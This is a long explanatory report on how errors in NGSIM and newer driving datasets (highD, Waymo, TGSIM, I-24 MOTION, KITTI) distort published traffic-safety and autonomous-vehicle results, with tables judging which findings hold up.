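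The filter may change measurements of ordinary driving only a little, but it drastically reduces those of emergency braking. If a driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared for one second, the filter lowers the peak to about 0.7, which is gentler than an ordinary stop at a traffic light. If the same braking lasts two seconds, the filtered peak is about 1.4. Thiemann and colleagues were studying following distances and lane changes, so their choice of filter was defensible, but a researcher who used it to count emergency stops would find almost none.

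Speeds were smoothed over a shorter time constant of 1 second, but even that affects time to collision (TTC). If a car 15 metres behind another closes at 4 metres per second for about a second, its TTC in the middle of that second is under 4 seconds. After smoothing, the calculated TTC is about 9 seconds.

Smoothing can also shift a car's recorded position, because it averages the positions before and after each moment, and that average is wrong whenever the speed is changing. Thiemann and colleagues show that the offset is half the acceleration times the variance of the filter's weights. With their half-second filter for positions, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared appears about 0.6 metres behind its true position. If only the follower is braking, the gap looks about 0.6 metres wider than it is.

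Conventional filters blur the moment a car stops or starts moving again, so when Coifman and Li re-extracted the trajectories, they identified the stops and isolated them before smoothing the rest. This works because a stop is easy to recognise in the video. Hard braking is more difficult to separate from noise in the published numbers, and FHWA notes that there is no established way to measure how accurate a smoothed trajectory is.

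### What happens to calibrated driver models

Studies of car-following models partly check this reasoning, because researchers have fitted the same models to data with different amounts of error. Ossen and Hoogendoorn (2008), in *Validity of Trajectory-Based Calibration Approach of Car-Following Models*, found that measurement errors in their artificial trajectories biased the fitted parameters. The errors also made the measure of fit less sensitive to the difference between good and bad parameters, and the best-fitting parameters did not always describe the driver's behaviour best.

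By contrast, Montanino and Punzo report in *Trajectory data reconstruction and simulation-based validation against macroscopic traffic patterns* (2015) that repairing the real I-80 trajectories had "very little impact on car-following calibration".

The explanation may be that the methods compare different things. In *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, Treiber and Kesting fitted a standard model in two ways to five minutes of driving by an instrumented car in a German city. A "local" fit compares the model's acceleration with the recorded acceleration at every moment. A "global" fit simulates the whole drive behind the recorded lead car and compares the simulated gaps with the recorded ones. The local fit gave a maximum acceleration for the driver of 0.51 metres per second squared, which they considered unrealistically low, while the global fits gave about 1.4.

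They then repeated the exercise on artificial data with added noise and a known maximum acceleration of 1.5. The only significant bias was that the local fit again underestimated the maximum acceleration. This agrees with the formulas, since position errors grow most in accelerations and least in gaps. Punzo also fitted the car-following model to the gaps, which probably helps explain why repairing the data made so little difference. Treiber and Kesting saw early signs that global fits also withstand NGSIM's errors, but wrote that this still needed systematic investigation.

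In another test, on the German data, widening the smoothing filter from 0.5 to 5 seconds lowered the comfortable braking in the local fit from 1.41 to 0.62 metres per second squared, and the maximum acceleration in the global fit from 1.37 to 1.00. The preferred time gap hardly changed. The error of the global fit kept falling, from 17.1% to 14.9%, so a model can evidently fit smoothed data better while describing the driver less accurately.

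Such changes would affect a safety simulation. In this model, a driver approaching a slower car wants an extra distance of *v*·Δ*v*/(2√(*ab*)), where *v* is the driver's speed, Δ*v* the closing speed, *a* the maximum acceleration and *b* the comfortable braking. At a speed of 15 metres per second and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, this distance is 44 metres with the local fit to lightly smoothed data and 75 metres with the fit to heavily smoothed data. With the second fit, the simulated driver therefore begins to slow down much earlier than the real one did.

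The good results for global fits do not apply to TTC. A global fit uses hundreds or thousands of frames, so errors in a few of them have little influence, but the lowest TTC of an encounter can come from a single frame.

| Error | Measure | Usual direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in positions | Average speed or gap | Little or none |
| Random noise in positions | Hardest braking | Too high, looks more dangerous |
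| Random noise in positions | Lowest TTC, or share of rare low TTCs | Minimum too low and share too high, looks more dangerous |
| Road counted twice | TTC while the follower crosses | Too low, looks more dangerous |
| Road counted twice | TTC while the leader crosses | Too high, looks safer |
| Same wrong scale for both cars | TTC | None |
| Heavy smoothing | Hardest braking | Too low, looks safer |
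| Heavy smoothing | Lowest TTC | Too high, looks safer |

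## Which published safety results rest on NGSIM, and do they survive?

In June 2026, researchers were still publishing safety results that depend on NGSIM. Some of their conclusions also hold on data from other cameras, so errors in NGSIM are very unlikely to have caused them. Comparisons between two methods are also fairly reliable if the errors affect both methods about equally. Absolute figures, such as a share of dangerous episodes or the probability of a crash, are much less reliable.

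### A driving program compared with people

When Zhu and colleagues compared their driving program with human drivers, errors in the NGSIM data mostly affected the results for the humans. Across 1,341 car-following episodes, each longer than 15 seconds, the lowest time to collision (TTC) was under 5 seconds in nearly 35% of episodes for the human drivers and about 8% for the program.

Each human driver's time to collision (TTC) depends on the recorded speeds of two cars, while the program's TTC depends only on the recorded speed of the car ahead. The simulation gives the program's car the human driver's starting gap and speed, then calculates its motion from the program's accelerations, so its speed has no measurement error. The program also responds to the recorded motion of the car ahead, including any errors, so it can slow down for braking that appears only in the data, whereas the human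 driver was reacting to the real car.

For example, suppose a driver stays 10 metres behind another car at exactly the same speed for 15 seconds. A false closing speed of 2 metres per second would lower the recorded TTC to 5 seconds. If each recorded speed has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second, and each error lasts about a second, as it might in smoothed data, this safe driver would have about a 3% chance of being counted as dangerous. If the errors changed with every frame, the chance would be about 30%. A program that drove the same way would have chances of only about 0.05% and 0.5%, because its own speed is exact. The standard deviation is an assumption, so we can conclude only that noise could explain anything from a little of the difference to most of it.

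The camera boundaries could matter even more. Montanino and Punzo's reconstructed trajectories, which Zhu and colleagues used, still include more than 3 metres of road twice between cameras 1 and 2. If filtering spreads the extra distance over one second, the driver in the example seems to approach the leader at over 3 metres per second, and the lowest TTC is about 3 seconds. If it spreads the distance over four seconds, the TTC stays above 10 seconds and the episode looks safe. The program's car never crosses from one camera's view into another, so this error cannot affect it. Each camera covers about 70 metres of road on average, so even at 5 metres per second most episodes would include a boundary.

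The program loses points when its TTC falls below the 7-second danger threshold, which comes from the same data. The penalty is the logarithm of TTC/7, so at a TTC of 5 seconds the program loses 0.34 points. That is about half of the 0.65 points it can earn by following 1.3 seconds behind the leader, the most common human choice. If false low TTCs had reduced the threshold from 8 seconds to 7, the penalty at 5 seconds would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.34.

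Zhu and colleagues also concluded that the program drives more comfortably than people, because its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stayed within 5 metres per second cubed, while people's stayed within 10. This conclusion is weaker than the one about safety, because calculating jerk magnifies position errors even more than calculating acceleration does.

Their paper contains no test on other data, but part of the comparison would be easy to repeat. The paper describes all three I-80 recording periods, but Montanino and Punzo released a reconstruction of only the first, so the 1,341 episodes presumably come from that quarter of an hour, which Coifman and Li later re-extracted from the video. Anyone could find the same cars in the new trajectories and recalculate the 35%. The program would probably still have fewer low TTCs than people, since it receives exact values for the gap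 and both speeds and is rewarded for avoiding low TTCs, but the size of its advantage could change.

### Crash probabilities in imitated traffic

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used NGSIM to create the traffic around a simulated self-driving car. They wanted to estimate how often the car would get into danger without putting anyone at risk. Serious accidents are so rare that a road test would need billions of miles to measure their frequency. In the simulation, the car under test drives along a 2-kilometre model of I-80 in Emeryville with five other cars that imitate NGSIM drivers.

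The simplest way to estimate the probability is to run the simulation many times and count the dangerous runs. O'Kelly and colleagues ran 1.3 million simulations of one driving system and counted a run as dangerous if the lowest TTC was 0.14 seconds or less. They measured TTC from the centre of the tested car, so even a crash gives a value above zero. They estimated 12.4 dangerous runs per million, with a standard error of 3.1, which implies only about 16 dangerous runs in total.

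Importance sampling needs fewer runs. It simulates traffic that is more dangerous than normal and corrects for this afterwards:

probability = (1/*N*) × sum of *P*₀(*X*)/*P*(*X*) over the dangerous runs

Here *N* is the number of runs, *X* is a run's starting positions, speeds and driver behaviour, *P*₀(*X*) is the probability density of *X* in normal traffic, and *P*(*X*) is its density in the more dangerous traffic. If a situation is twenty times as common in the dangerous traffic, each run in which it leads to danger counts as a twentieth of a run. O'Kelly and colleagues found the dangerous traffic by repeatedly picking out the most dangerous runs and making similar ones more likely. This traffic boxed in the tested car, with the cars behind it driving 20% faster, and produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as normal traffic did.

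This gain in efficiency doesn't require NGSIM to be accurate, because both methods estimate the same probability in the same simulated world. The probability does depend on the traffic model, and O'Kelly and colleagues say the figure is meaningful only as far as one can estimate normal traffic from data. The standard error of 3.1 covers only the chance variation from running a limited number of simulations, not errors in the traffic model.

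The results also suggest that small errors in the model could greatly change the estimate. Raising the TTC limit from 0.14 to 0.15 seconds increased the estimate from 12.4 to 80.6 per million, and raising it to 0.20 seconds increased it to 1,860. If simulated drivers kept slightly different distances than real drivers do, the estimated probability could change by a similar factor.

The model has another weakness besides NGSIM. The imitated drivers' behaviour comes from the data, but O'Kelly and colleagues "postulated" the starting positions and speeds. For example, every car starts at between 10 and 20 metres per second, with speeds near 15 the most likely. So even if the trajectories had been perfect, 12.4 per million would not be a crash rate for the real I-80.

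### How errors get into an imitated driver

O'Kelly and colleagues relied on an imitation method that *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) had applied to NGSIM. The method trains two neural networks against each other. One drives a simulated car. The other takes a traffic situation and the driver's response, and classifies the response as coming from either NGSIM or the driving network. The driving network earns a reward when its response is classified as coming from NGSIM, so its driving gradually becomes more like the recordings.

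The classifier can use any difference between the recordings and the driving network's behaviour, even one that doesn't reflect how real people drive. If the recorded cars surge forward at camera boundaries, the driving network can get a higher reward by surging too. Kuefler and colleagues gave the network the car's speed, size and position in the lane and the distances to surrounding vehicles, but not the car's position along the freeway, so at most it could learn that drivers sometimes speed up for no visible reason.

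Kuefler and colleagues smoothed the I-80 and US 101 trajectories with a Kalman filter, which combines each recorded position with a prediction from a simple model of how a car moves. The filter removes much of the noise but leaves the extra distance at the boundaries. O'Kelly and colleagues don't state which version of NGSIM they used, so it's unclear whether their probability is too high or too low. Noisy trajectories would produce erratic simulated drivers and probably too many dangerous runs, while heavily smoothed ones would produce drivers who rarely brake hard and probably too few dangerous runs.

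The evidence that simulated drivers trained by imitation are realistic also comes from NGSIM. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that Kuefler's simulated drivers matched the dataset in speed, acceleration, jerk, time to collision and the frequency of hard braking. But position errors distort these quantities most, so the match could mean that the simulated drivers reproduce the dataset's errors.

Later work used the same kind of test. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) describes simulated drivers trained on the first 15 minutes of the US 101 data and compared with the other 30. This guards against a network that has merely memorised its training data, but not against errors from the cameras and tracking software, which were the same throughout. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) also used NGSIM in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial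 Imitation Learning*, although they emphasise that a simulation must reflect real driving accurately to be useful. Comparing the simulated drivers with trajectories from a different source would be a better test.

### Attacks that also work on other data

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used several sources in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. A self-driving car continually predicts where nearby vehicles will go. Zhang and colleagues studied whether an attacker could mislead it by driving a slightly altered path, never more than a metre from the normal one. In one example, the attacker stays in its lane but seems about to leave it, and the self-driving car brakes hard.

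The paper tested three prediction models on NGSIM and on two datasets from city streets, Apolloscape and nuScenes. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions, before and after the attack. The percentages are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Prediction model | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 m (+262%) | 7.29 → 9.24 m (+27%) | 5.46 → 8.32 m (+52%) |
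| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 m (+138%) | 5.44 → 7.05 m (+30%) | 5.28 → 7.83 m (+48%) |
| Trajectron++ without a map | 1.31 → 7.11 m (+443%) | 2.31 → 9.64 m (+317%) | 5.31 → 8.73 m (+64%) |

The attack increased the error in every case, so the main conclusion would stand without the NGSIM results. The tests of possible defences used only Apolloscape, so they do not depend on NGSIM.

The size of the effect varies widely. Two of the three models were least affected on NGSIM, but they aren't necessarily more robust on freeways, since the NGSIM attacker had the least freedom to manoeuvre. To keep the attacks realistic, Zhang and colleagues limited the attacker's acceleration to within three standard deviations of the average in each dataset. For acceleration along the road, the limit was 9.9 metres per second squared on Apolloscape, 2.6 on nuScenes and 1.5 on NGSIM.

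That limit is too low for the original NGSIM files. Thiemann and colleagues found that about 10% of accelerations in them are beyond 3 metres per second squared. If the average is near zero, the standard deviation must be at least √(0.1 × 3²), or 0.95, and the limit at least 2.8. Zhang and colleagues evidently used smoother trajectories or calculated acceleration differently. If smoothing removed some real hard braking, the limit would be too strict, and the prediction models would look more robust than they are.

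The datasets differ in other ways too. The models had to predict 3 seconds ahead on Apolloscape, 5 on NGSIM and 6 on nuScenes, and city traffic turns and stops more than freeway traffic does. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the attack works in general, but not that any particular difference in the results comes from NGSIM's errors.

### A ranking that changes with the dataset

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI2-Active Safety*, also tested prediction models on two datasets, but the result was less favorable to one of their claims. They want to warn drivers of collisions earlier by predicting how nearby vehicles will move. Ordinary TTC assumes both vehicles will keep their current speed. Wu and colleagues argue that this assumption soon leads to large errors, and so to dangerously optimistic estimates of the time left before a collision.

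On NGSIM, predicting a constant speed was the worst of nine methods. Its typical error after 50 frames was 4.90 metres, compared with 2.75 for the paper's own model. On highD, which a drone recorded above German freeways, the paper's model was again the best, with an error of 0.41 metres. But constant speed had an error of 1.12 metres and beat six of the eight learned models. The model's lead therefore doesn't depend on NGSIM, but the paper's case against ordinary TTC looks much weaker on highD.

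NGSIM's errors may be part of the reason, since false changes of speed in the recordings make a constant speed look like a bad prediction. Real differences in traffic may also contribute, because speeds change more in a jam than on an open road. The datasets' different frame rates cannot explain the change in ranking, because constant speed was already last on NGSIM after 20 frames, or 2 seconds. They do make the results harder to compare, since NGSIM has 10 frames per second and the original highD recordings have 25, so 50 frames could mean 5 seconds in one and 2 in the other.

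### Crashes with replayed cars

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) used NGSIM as the final test for a lane-changing program. The program was trained in a simulator and then placed among vehicles that repeat their recorded movements on US 101. It crashed in 9% of the test drives, compared with 15% for a program trained with PPO-Lag, a standard learning method with a safety constraint.

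The replayed vehicles cannot respond to the program's car. If that car moves in front of one, the replayed vehicle drives into it, where a real driver would probably have braked. Kuefler and colleagues added emergency braking to their replayed cars to deal with this, but Huang and colleagues describe no such addition. Errors in the recordings could cause further crashes, for example if a vehicle behind the program's car jumped forward. Both problems make the crash ratios too high.

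These errors do not necessarily reverse the comparison, because every program drove among the same recorded traffic. But they could change it if one program tends to leave smaller gaps than another, which would make it more exposed to false jumps. Huang and colleagues do not state which version of the trajectories they replayed, and nobody has measured the camera overlaps at US 101 as Coifman and Li did at I-80.

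Two other programs in the test crashed in 10% and 11% of drives, nearly as rarely as the new program. Huang and colleagues ran 100 test drives for each of several random starting points of the training. With 100 drives in total, the standard error of a 9% crash rate would be nearly 3 percentage points, so even the difference between 9% and 15% could be chance. With 500 drives, that difference would probably be real, but the difference between 9% and 10% would still mean little.

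The paper's headline result, a 75% reduction in crashes compared with PPO-Lag, comes from its own simulator, where the new program crashed in 1% to 2% of drives. That result depends on how realistic the simulator is, not on NGSIM. For the NGSIM results, it would help to replay the recordings without the program and count how often the recorded vehicles run into each other. Any such collisions would be errors in the data.

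### When the dataset gets the blame

Dataset errors can also become an excuse for poor results. In *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones*, Laughter (2026) trained a program to predict how vehicles move where traffic merges, and deliberately used the original NGSIM files unfiltered. In 72% to 83% of the predictions for NGSIM, at least two vehicles came within 2 metres of each other, which Laughter counts as a collision. Laughter advises caution with these figures and attributes the program's poor performance to NGSIM's measurement errors.

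But those errors are too small to explain it. Over the first second, the predicted positions were wrong by 17.4 metres on average. Predicting that every car would stop instantly would probably have been more accurate, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second is on average only 11 metres from its starting point over the ten frames of that second. The constant-speed prediction that Wu and colleagues tested on NGSIM was off by about half a metre after one second. Laughter's program also did much better on drone recordings from Nanjing, where it was off by 4.1 metres before it was trained on any data from that site. These results suggest a mistake in how the program processed the NGSIM files.

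One possible mistake concerns the field that identifies the vehicle ahead. Laughter treats a value of 0 as invalid and says such values corrupt the program's picture of the traffic. But 0 probably just means that the data contain no vehicle ahead. This is bound to happen, because NGSIM left some vehicles out, and a vehicle near the end of the filmed section may be following one that has already left it. If 0 does mean this, a program should treat it as an empty road, and the fault would be in how Laughter used the data.

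The vehicle counts are also suspicious. Laughter lists 1,600 vehicles for US 101 and 2,500 for I-80, whereas Thiemann and colleagues list 6,101 and 5,648 trajectories. The lower counts could arise if vehicle IDs restart in each recording period and Laughter counted each ID only once. A program that made the same mistake would join the movements of different vehicles into one trajectory, which could easily produce errors of 17 metres.

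The collision measure also has problems. After further training on drone data, the program's average error over the first second fell to less than a metre at a second site in Nanjing, where traffic was flowing freely, but the collision rate there was still 95%. The measure counts a whole prediction as a collision if any two vehicles in it come too close, however many it contains. As Laughter describes it, the TTC measure doesn't require the two vehicles to be in the same lane, so ordinary overtaking could count as a near miss. Calculating the same rates for the recorded vehicles, which presumably did not crash, would show how many of these collisions come from the measure. Laughter does not report those rates, and interprets the high share of low TTCs as evidence that merging leaves little room for safety.

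### Which results hold up

The table sorts the main results by how much confidence they deserve, given NGSIM's known errors and each study's other weaknesses. "Unreliable" means a figure is not a sound basis for conclusions about real traffic, even if nobody has calculated a better one.

| Verdict | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely robust | Small changes to a vehicle's path can mislead prediction models (Zhang and colleagues) | The attack also works on two datasets from other sources |
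| Likely robust | Importance sampling finds dangerous runs more efficiently (O'Kelly and colleagues) | Both methods sample the same simulated world |
| Likely robust | Their new model predicts positions better than eight alternatives (Wu and colleagues) | It is also the best on highD |
| Uncertain | The driving program has fewer low TTCs than people (Zhu and colleagues) | Plausible, but measurement errors mostly affect the human side |
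| Uncertain | Imitated drivers behave like real ones (Kuefler and colleagues) | The drivers learned from NGSIM, and so did the test of their realism |
| Uncertain | Ordinary TTC is dangerously optimistic (Wu and colleagues) | Constant-speed predictions do far better on highD |
| Uncertain | The new program crashes less than PPO-Lag on US 101, 9% against 15% (Huang and colleagues) | Replayed cars cannot react, and the difference may be partly chance |
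| Unreliable | People come within 5 seconds of a collision in 35% of episodes (Zhu and colleagues) | Noise and camera boundaries can both create false low TTCs |
| Unreliable | 12.4 dangerous runs per million as a rate for real roads (O'Kelly and colleagues) | It depends on imitated drivers and assumed starting conditions, and is very sensitive to the TTC limit |
| Unreliable | Predicted collision rates of 72% to 83% (Laughter) | The prediction errors are too large for NGSIM to explain, and the collision measure is doubtful |

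## Do newer driving datasets escape the problem?

Newer datasets largely avoid NGSIM's most damaging fault, the badly joined camera views, but have other faults. Drone recordings are precise but cover only a few hundred metres of road. Recordings from self-driving cars pass through private software that smooths them by an unknown amount. Human annotators have overlooked pedestrians and trucks in the images used to train vision software to recognise traffic. Some of the new data are also harder to check than NGSIM, because the video is not public.

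### Drone video

*The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) presents the trajectories of 110,000 vehicles on German freeways near Cologne. A drone hovered beside the road and filmed about 420 metres of it with a single camera. There are therefore no boundaries between camera views where software could count the same stretch of road twice, and because the drone filmed from above, no vehicle hides another.

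The paper reports mean position errors below 3 centimetres, based on a comparison with vehicles marked by hand. If those marks were on the same images, the comparison measures how well the software located each vehicle in the image, but it cannot reveal a wrong scale in the conversion from pixels to metres. The paper also gives the error after smoothing as about one pixel, or 10 centimetres, which is compatible with the first figure if the 3 centimetres is an average in which opposite errors cancel.

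Even errors this small make smoothing necessary. At highD's 25 frames per second, independent position errors of 3 centimetres would produce an acceleration error of 46 metres per second squared. Krajewski and colleagues smooth each trajectory with a method that assumes constant acceleration, but they don't report how much the smoothing reduces peak deceleration in emergency braking.

The short stretch of road is a more obvious limit. Half the vehicles are visible for less than 13.6 seconds, so most vehicles are not in view long enough for the episodes of over 15 seconds that Zhu and colleagues took from NGSIM.

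It also hides what drivers are reacting to. In March 2025, Wang and Gao examined 10,127 lane changes at the site with the most recordings in *Lane Change Inconsistencies in the highD Dataset*. Drivers who change lanes by choice usually want to go faster. Five seconds after the change, vehicles travelling rightward in the image were on average 0.50 metres per second faster, but those travelling leftward were 0.39 metres per second slower.

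Wang and Gao suspect that there are ramps just outside the picture, but they cannot check because the exact location is secret. Some drivers heading left may have been moving over to leave the freeway, and some heading right may have just joined it. When Wang and Gao excluded the leftward drivers' moves towards the suspected exit, the loss of speed disappeared.

That test is weaker than it looks, because moving towards the exit side usually means joining slower traffic. Excluding such moves would raise the average on almost any freeway. Their figures also allow a fuller comparison:

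| Average speed change after five seconds | Rightward traffic | Leftward traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Driver moves to the left | +0.81 m/s | −0.01 m/s |
| Driver moves to the right | +0.23 m/s | −0.68 m/s |

Rightward traffic does better by 0.8 to 0.9 metres per second whichever way the driver moves, so the cause seems to affect traffic in general, not just drivers who are leaving. Nearby ramps or a hill could do this. So could a gradual change of scale across the image, which would be a measurement error. A limit of the site is more likely than an error, because the drone landed for a new battery between recordings and the same distortion would have had to recur over many flights. Measuring the painted lane lines in the aerial photo that comes with each recording could rule out the change of scale.

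Either way, a model of voluntary lane changes fitted to the leftward traffic would predict that drivers change lanes to slow down. Wang and Gao recommend selecting suitable trajectories first and report similar inconsistencies at the other sites.

### Robotaxis filmed from a helicopter

Sensors on a vehicle can record any road it drives on, but their accuracy falls with distance and other traffic can block their view. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is also limited to 20-second clips. Waymo's software estimates each position from both earlier and later sensor readings. This smooths the tracks, and Waymo provides no error estimate for them.

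To check the dataset, Zhang and colleagues filmed driverless robotaxis from a helicopter at 500 feet in Phoenix and Chandler in January 2023. They estimated their own error from the 60 hand-checked distances described earlier, which covered periods from under 17 seconds to over 80 so that short trips would not dominate. The error for one vehicle had a standard deviation of 1.08 metres, which implies about 1.5 metres for the gap between two vehicles if their errors are independent.

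The first comparison needed no correction for this error. Zhang and colleagues used the video to time by hand when each vehicle set off after a traffic light turned green, accurate to about a tenth of a second. Robotaxis in Phoenix had a headway (the time between one vehicle and the next) of about 2 seconds, shorter than any robotaxi headway in the Waymo data. However, the Phoenix sample contained only seven such headways.

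For braking and lane changes, they had to use the computer-tracked positions. Errors in these could make driving in Phoenix look more different from the Waymo data than it was. They corrected for this with simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), a statistical method from 1994. Nobody can subtract unknown errors from a recording, but it is possible to add more errors of the same kind and see how the result changes. The method has three steps:

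1. Calculate the result from the original recordings. Here the result was a measure of how much two drives differ in gap, speed and closing speed. It allows for timing, so two drivers who brake in the same way at different moments count as similar.
2. Add random errors to the Phoenix recordings that double the variance of the error, then errors that triple it. Repeat this with many random draws and average the results.
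3. Fit a curve through the three results and extend it back to the point where the error would be zero.

Zhang and colleagues used a quadratic curve, for which the last step reduces to a short formula:

corrected result = 3*T*₁ − 3*T*₂ + *T*₃

*T*₁ is the original result, *T*₂ the result with doubled error variance and *T*₃ the result with tripled variance. If these were 1.00, 1.20 and 1.36, for example, the corrected result would be 0.76.

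The correction works only if the curve keeps its shape down to zero and the added errors resemble the real ones. The second condition is doubtful because Zhang and colleagues added an independent error to every frame, although they note that the real errors are correlated. The correction could therefore be too large or too small.

After the correction, 38 stops behind another vehicle in Phoenix still differed more from 775 stops in the Waymo data than the Waymo stops differed from one another. Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the data 5,000 times and never got a difference that large. For lane changes, with 13 from Phoenix and 200 from Waymo, fewer than 1% of shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one. If they shuffled individual comparisons, as their formula indicates, these tests overstate the certainty, because each Phoenix stop appears in 775 comparisons.

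They conclude that the Waymo data underrepresent short headways and abrupt braking. The evidence on abrupt braking is indirect, since their measure shows that the stops differ but not that the Phoenix ones are more abrupt. They do not compare peak braking directly, which would be more convincing.

### Why the gap may not be an error

Zhang and colleagues caution that their study is not a controlled experiment. They filmed a small part of the Phoenix area in 2023, while the Waymo data cover several US cities and date from before 2021. The robotaxis' software changed considerably in between. The two datasets also differ in their sensors and smoothing methods.

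Any of these differences could produce the same result. An older, more cautious robotaxi would leave long headways even if the data were perfect, and smoothing could make a brisk start look hesitant. To separate the causes, someone would have to film the cars while their own sensors record them.

Human drivers' headways in Phoenix did not differ significantly from those in the Waymo data. Software updates don't change how humans drive, so this suggests that new robotaxi software explains at least part of the gap. But Zhang and colleagues also compared the Waymo data with a 2005 study of traffic-camera video from three US intersections. Human headways in the Waymo data were 0.2 to 0.6 seconds longer at every position in the queue. The difference could be a measurement error, or drivers in other places and years may have set off faster.

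Zhang and colleagues conclude that the differences stem "not from data quality but from underlying behavioral characteristics". This claim is stronger than their own caveats support, because SIMEX corrected only the errors in the helicopter data, and the size of the errors in the Waymo data remains unknown.

It may not matter much for a safety claim whether the Waymo recordings are inaccurate or just old. A simulation that uses them to represent current robotaxis will be wrong either way.

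### Missing pedestrians and trucks

Self-driving cars and trajectory software both depend on detectors, programs that find vehicles and people in images or laser scans. Detectors learn from examples in which annotators have drawn boxes around objects and named their categories. The main problem with these labels is that annotators overlook some objects.

*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) examines the public Lyft Level 5 dataset and an internal one, both labelled by leading commercial companies. In one Lyft scene, the annotators missed a truck within 25 metres of the self-driving car.

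Kang and colleagues developed a tool that learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal. It then looks for plausible objects that a detector tracks consistently across frames but no annotator has labelled, and ranks them for a human to check. It found up to 75% of the errors, and its suggestions were correct up to twice as often as those from hand-written rules.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a popular set of street scenes recorded from a car, were missing or inaccurate. The semi-automatic method it proposes missed up to 66% of the errors. The paper also warns that careless correction can introduce more errors than it removes.

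Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, extended the check to seven categories in KITTI and to three other datasets, including Cityscapes, which also contains street scenes. Annotators searched each image in three rounds, and at least 11 people voted on the category of each object. The resulting labels contain 60% more objects than the originals in KITTI and 5% more in Cityscapes.

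The KITTI figure is not an error rate, because the original annotators had deliberately marked some areas as "don't care" regions. Many of the other additions were small or partly hidden. Penquitt and colleagues therefore also give a stricter count, limited to objects at least 40 pixels tall whose category had at least 80% support among annotators. The percentages are relative to the number of original labels:

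| Fault | KITTI, all objects | KITTI, strict | Cityscapes, all objects | Cityscapes, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object missing | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Box badly placed | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong category | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The strict count is the better measure of clear mistakes, but it is less useful for judging safety because it could easily exclude a child half hidden behind a parked car. Experts who reviewed a sample of KITTI images estimated that even the new labels miss 11.6% of visible objects, compared with 41.5% for the originals.

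If a pedestrian is missing from the test labels, a detector isn't penalized for overlooking that person and may be penalized for a false alarm if it finds them. The published share of pedestrians detected can therefore be too high, especially for small and hidden pedestrians, whom annotators often miss. Penquitt and colleagues found that correcting the labels changed the models' scores but left their ranking largely stable. The stable ranking is reassuring for someone choosing a detector, but less so for a safety case that depends on the share of pedestrians detected.

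### NGSIM's successors

The Federal Highway Administration's successor to NGSIM includes partly automated cars and covers freeways in and near Chicago and Washington, as well as streets around a university campus. Talebpour, Mahmassani and Hamdar (2024) report in *Third Generation Simulation (TGSIM) Data* that the team filmed from helicopters where it could, and from overpasses and buildings in Washington.

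There is little published evidence of accuracy. The report states that satellite positioning in the test cars "formed the ground truth" for some of the recordings. But its validation section describes phone GPS that was "not very accurate", and the team could not match it point by point with the video because the video had no time stamps. The team used the GPS to tune the smoothing filter and checked the trajectories by eye, and the validation section gives no error in metres.

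The nearest substitute for an error figure from the I-294 freeway near Chicago is the 1.08 metres from the Phoenix study, which Talebpour co-wrote using similar methods. The helicopter flew about twice as high over I-294 as in Phoenix, so the errors at I-294 could well be larger.

Overpasses also leave gaps in the data. On I-395 in Washington, three of them hide 80 metres of a section about half a kilometre long. The team filled the gaps by linear interpolation, so a car that braked and recovered under a bridge would appear to have driven through at a nearly constant speed. These interpolated stretches are documented, unlike the constant-speed stretches in NGSIM, and Talebpour and colleagues advise researchers to consider leaving them out. The official catalogue entry, the ITS Joint Program Office's *Third Generation Simulation Data (TGSIM)* (2026), suggests uses for the data and explains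 how to cite them, but has no accuracy figures.

I-24 MOTION, a permanent installation near Nashville, comes with much better evidence. *I-24 MOTION* (Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes 276 cameras on 40 poles that cover 6.75 kilometres of freeway. To test the system, people marked more than 600,000 vehicle positions by hand in video from 18 of the cameras. The error in recorded positions along the road averaged only 6 centimetres, but its standard deviation was 0.8 metres. In light traffic, about a quarter of the recorded trajectories matched no real vehicle. Most of these were probably short fragments, since 97% of individual positions matched a real vehicle.

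Gloudemans and colleagues consider the data ready for studying how traffic jams spread, but time-to-collision needs more accuracy. The data give the position of each vehicle's rear, so calculating a gap requires two positions and the follower's length, each with a similar error. If the three errors are independent, the error in the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.4 metres. Gloudemans and colleagues leave ensuring physically possible gaps to future versions.

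They also list the known faults, including one that resembles NGSIM's. Heat and sunlight bend the poles slightly, which shifts the cameras. As a result, positions are missing or appear twice in strips of road a few feet wide. The first release also has a gap where a car had hit one of the poles.

Outsiders will find it hard to add to that list. The project generally doesn't keep its video, because the footage could identify people and is large, at about 47 terabytes for the first release alone. Coifman and Li could trace NGSIM's errors to the cameras only because the original video still existed.

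## How common are wrong labels in machine-learning benchmarks, and do they change which model wins?

Audits of popular benchmarks usually find that a few percent of the recorded answers are wrong. But about 12% are wrong in ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, and perhaps a quarter in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for language models. Correcting the errors rarely changes the overall ranking of models by much, but it can reverse the order of models with similar scores.

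### Ten test sets

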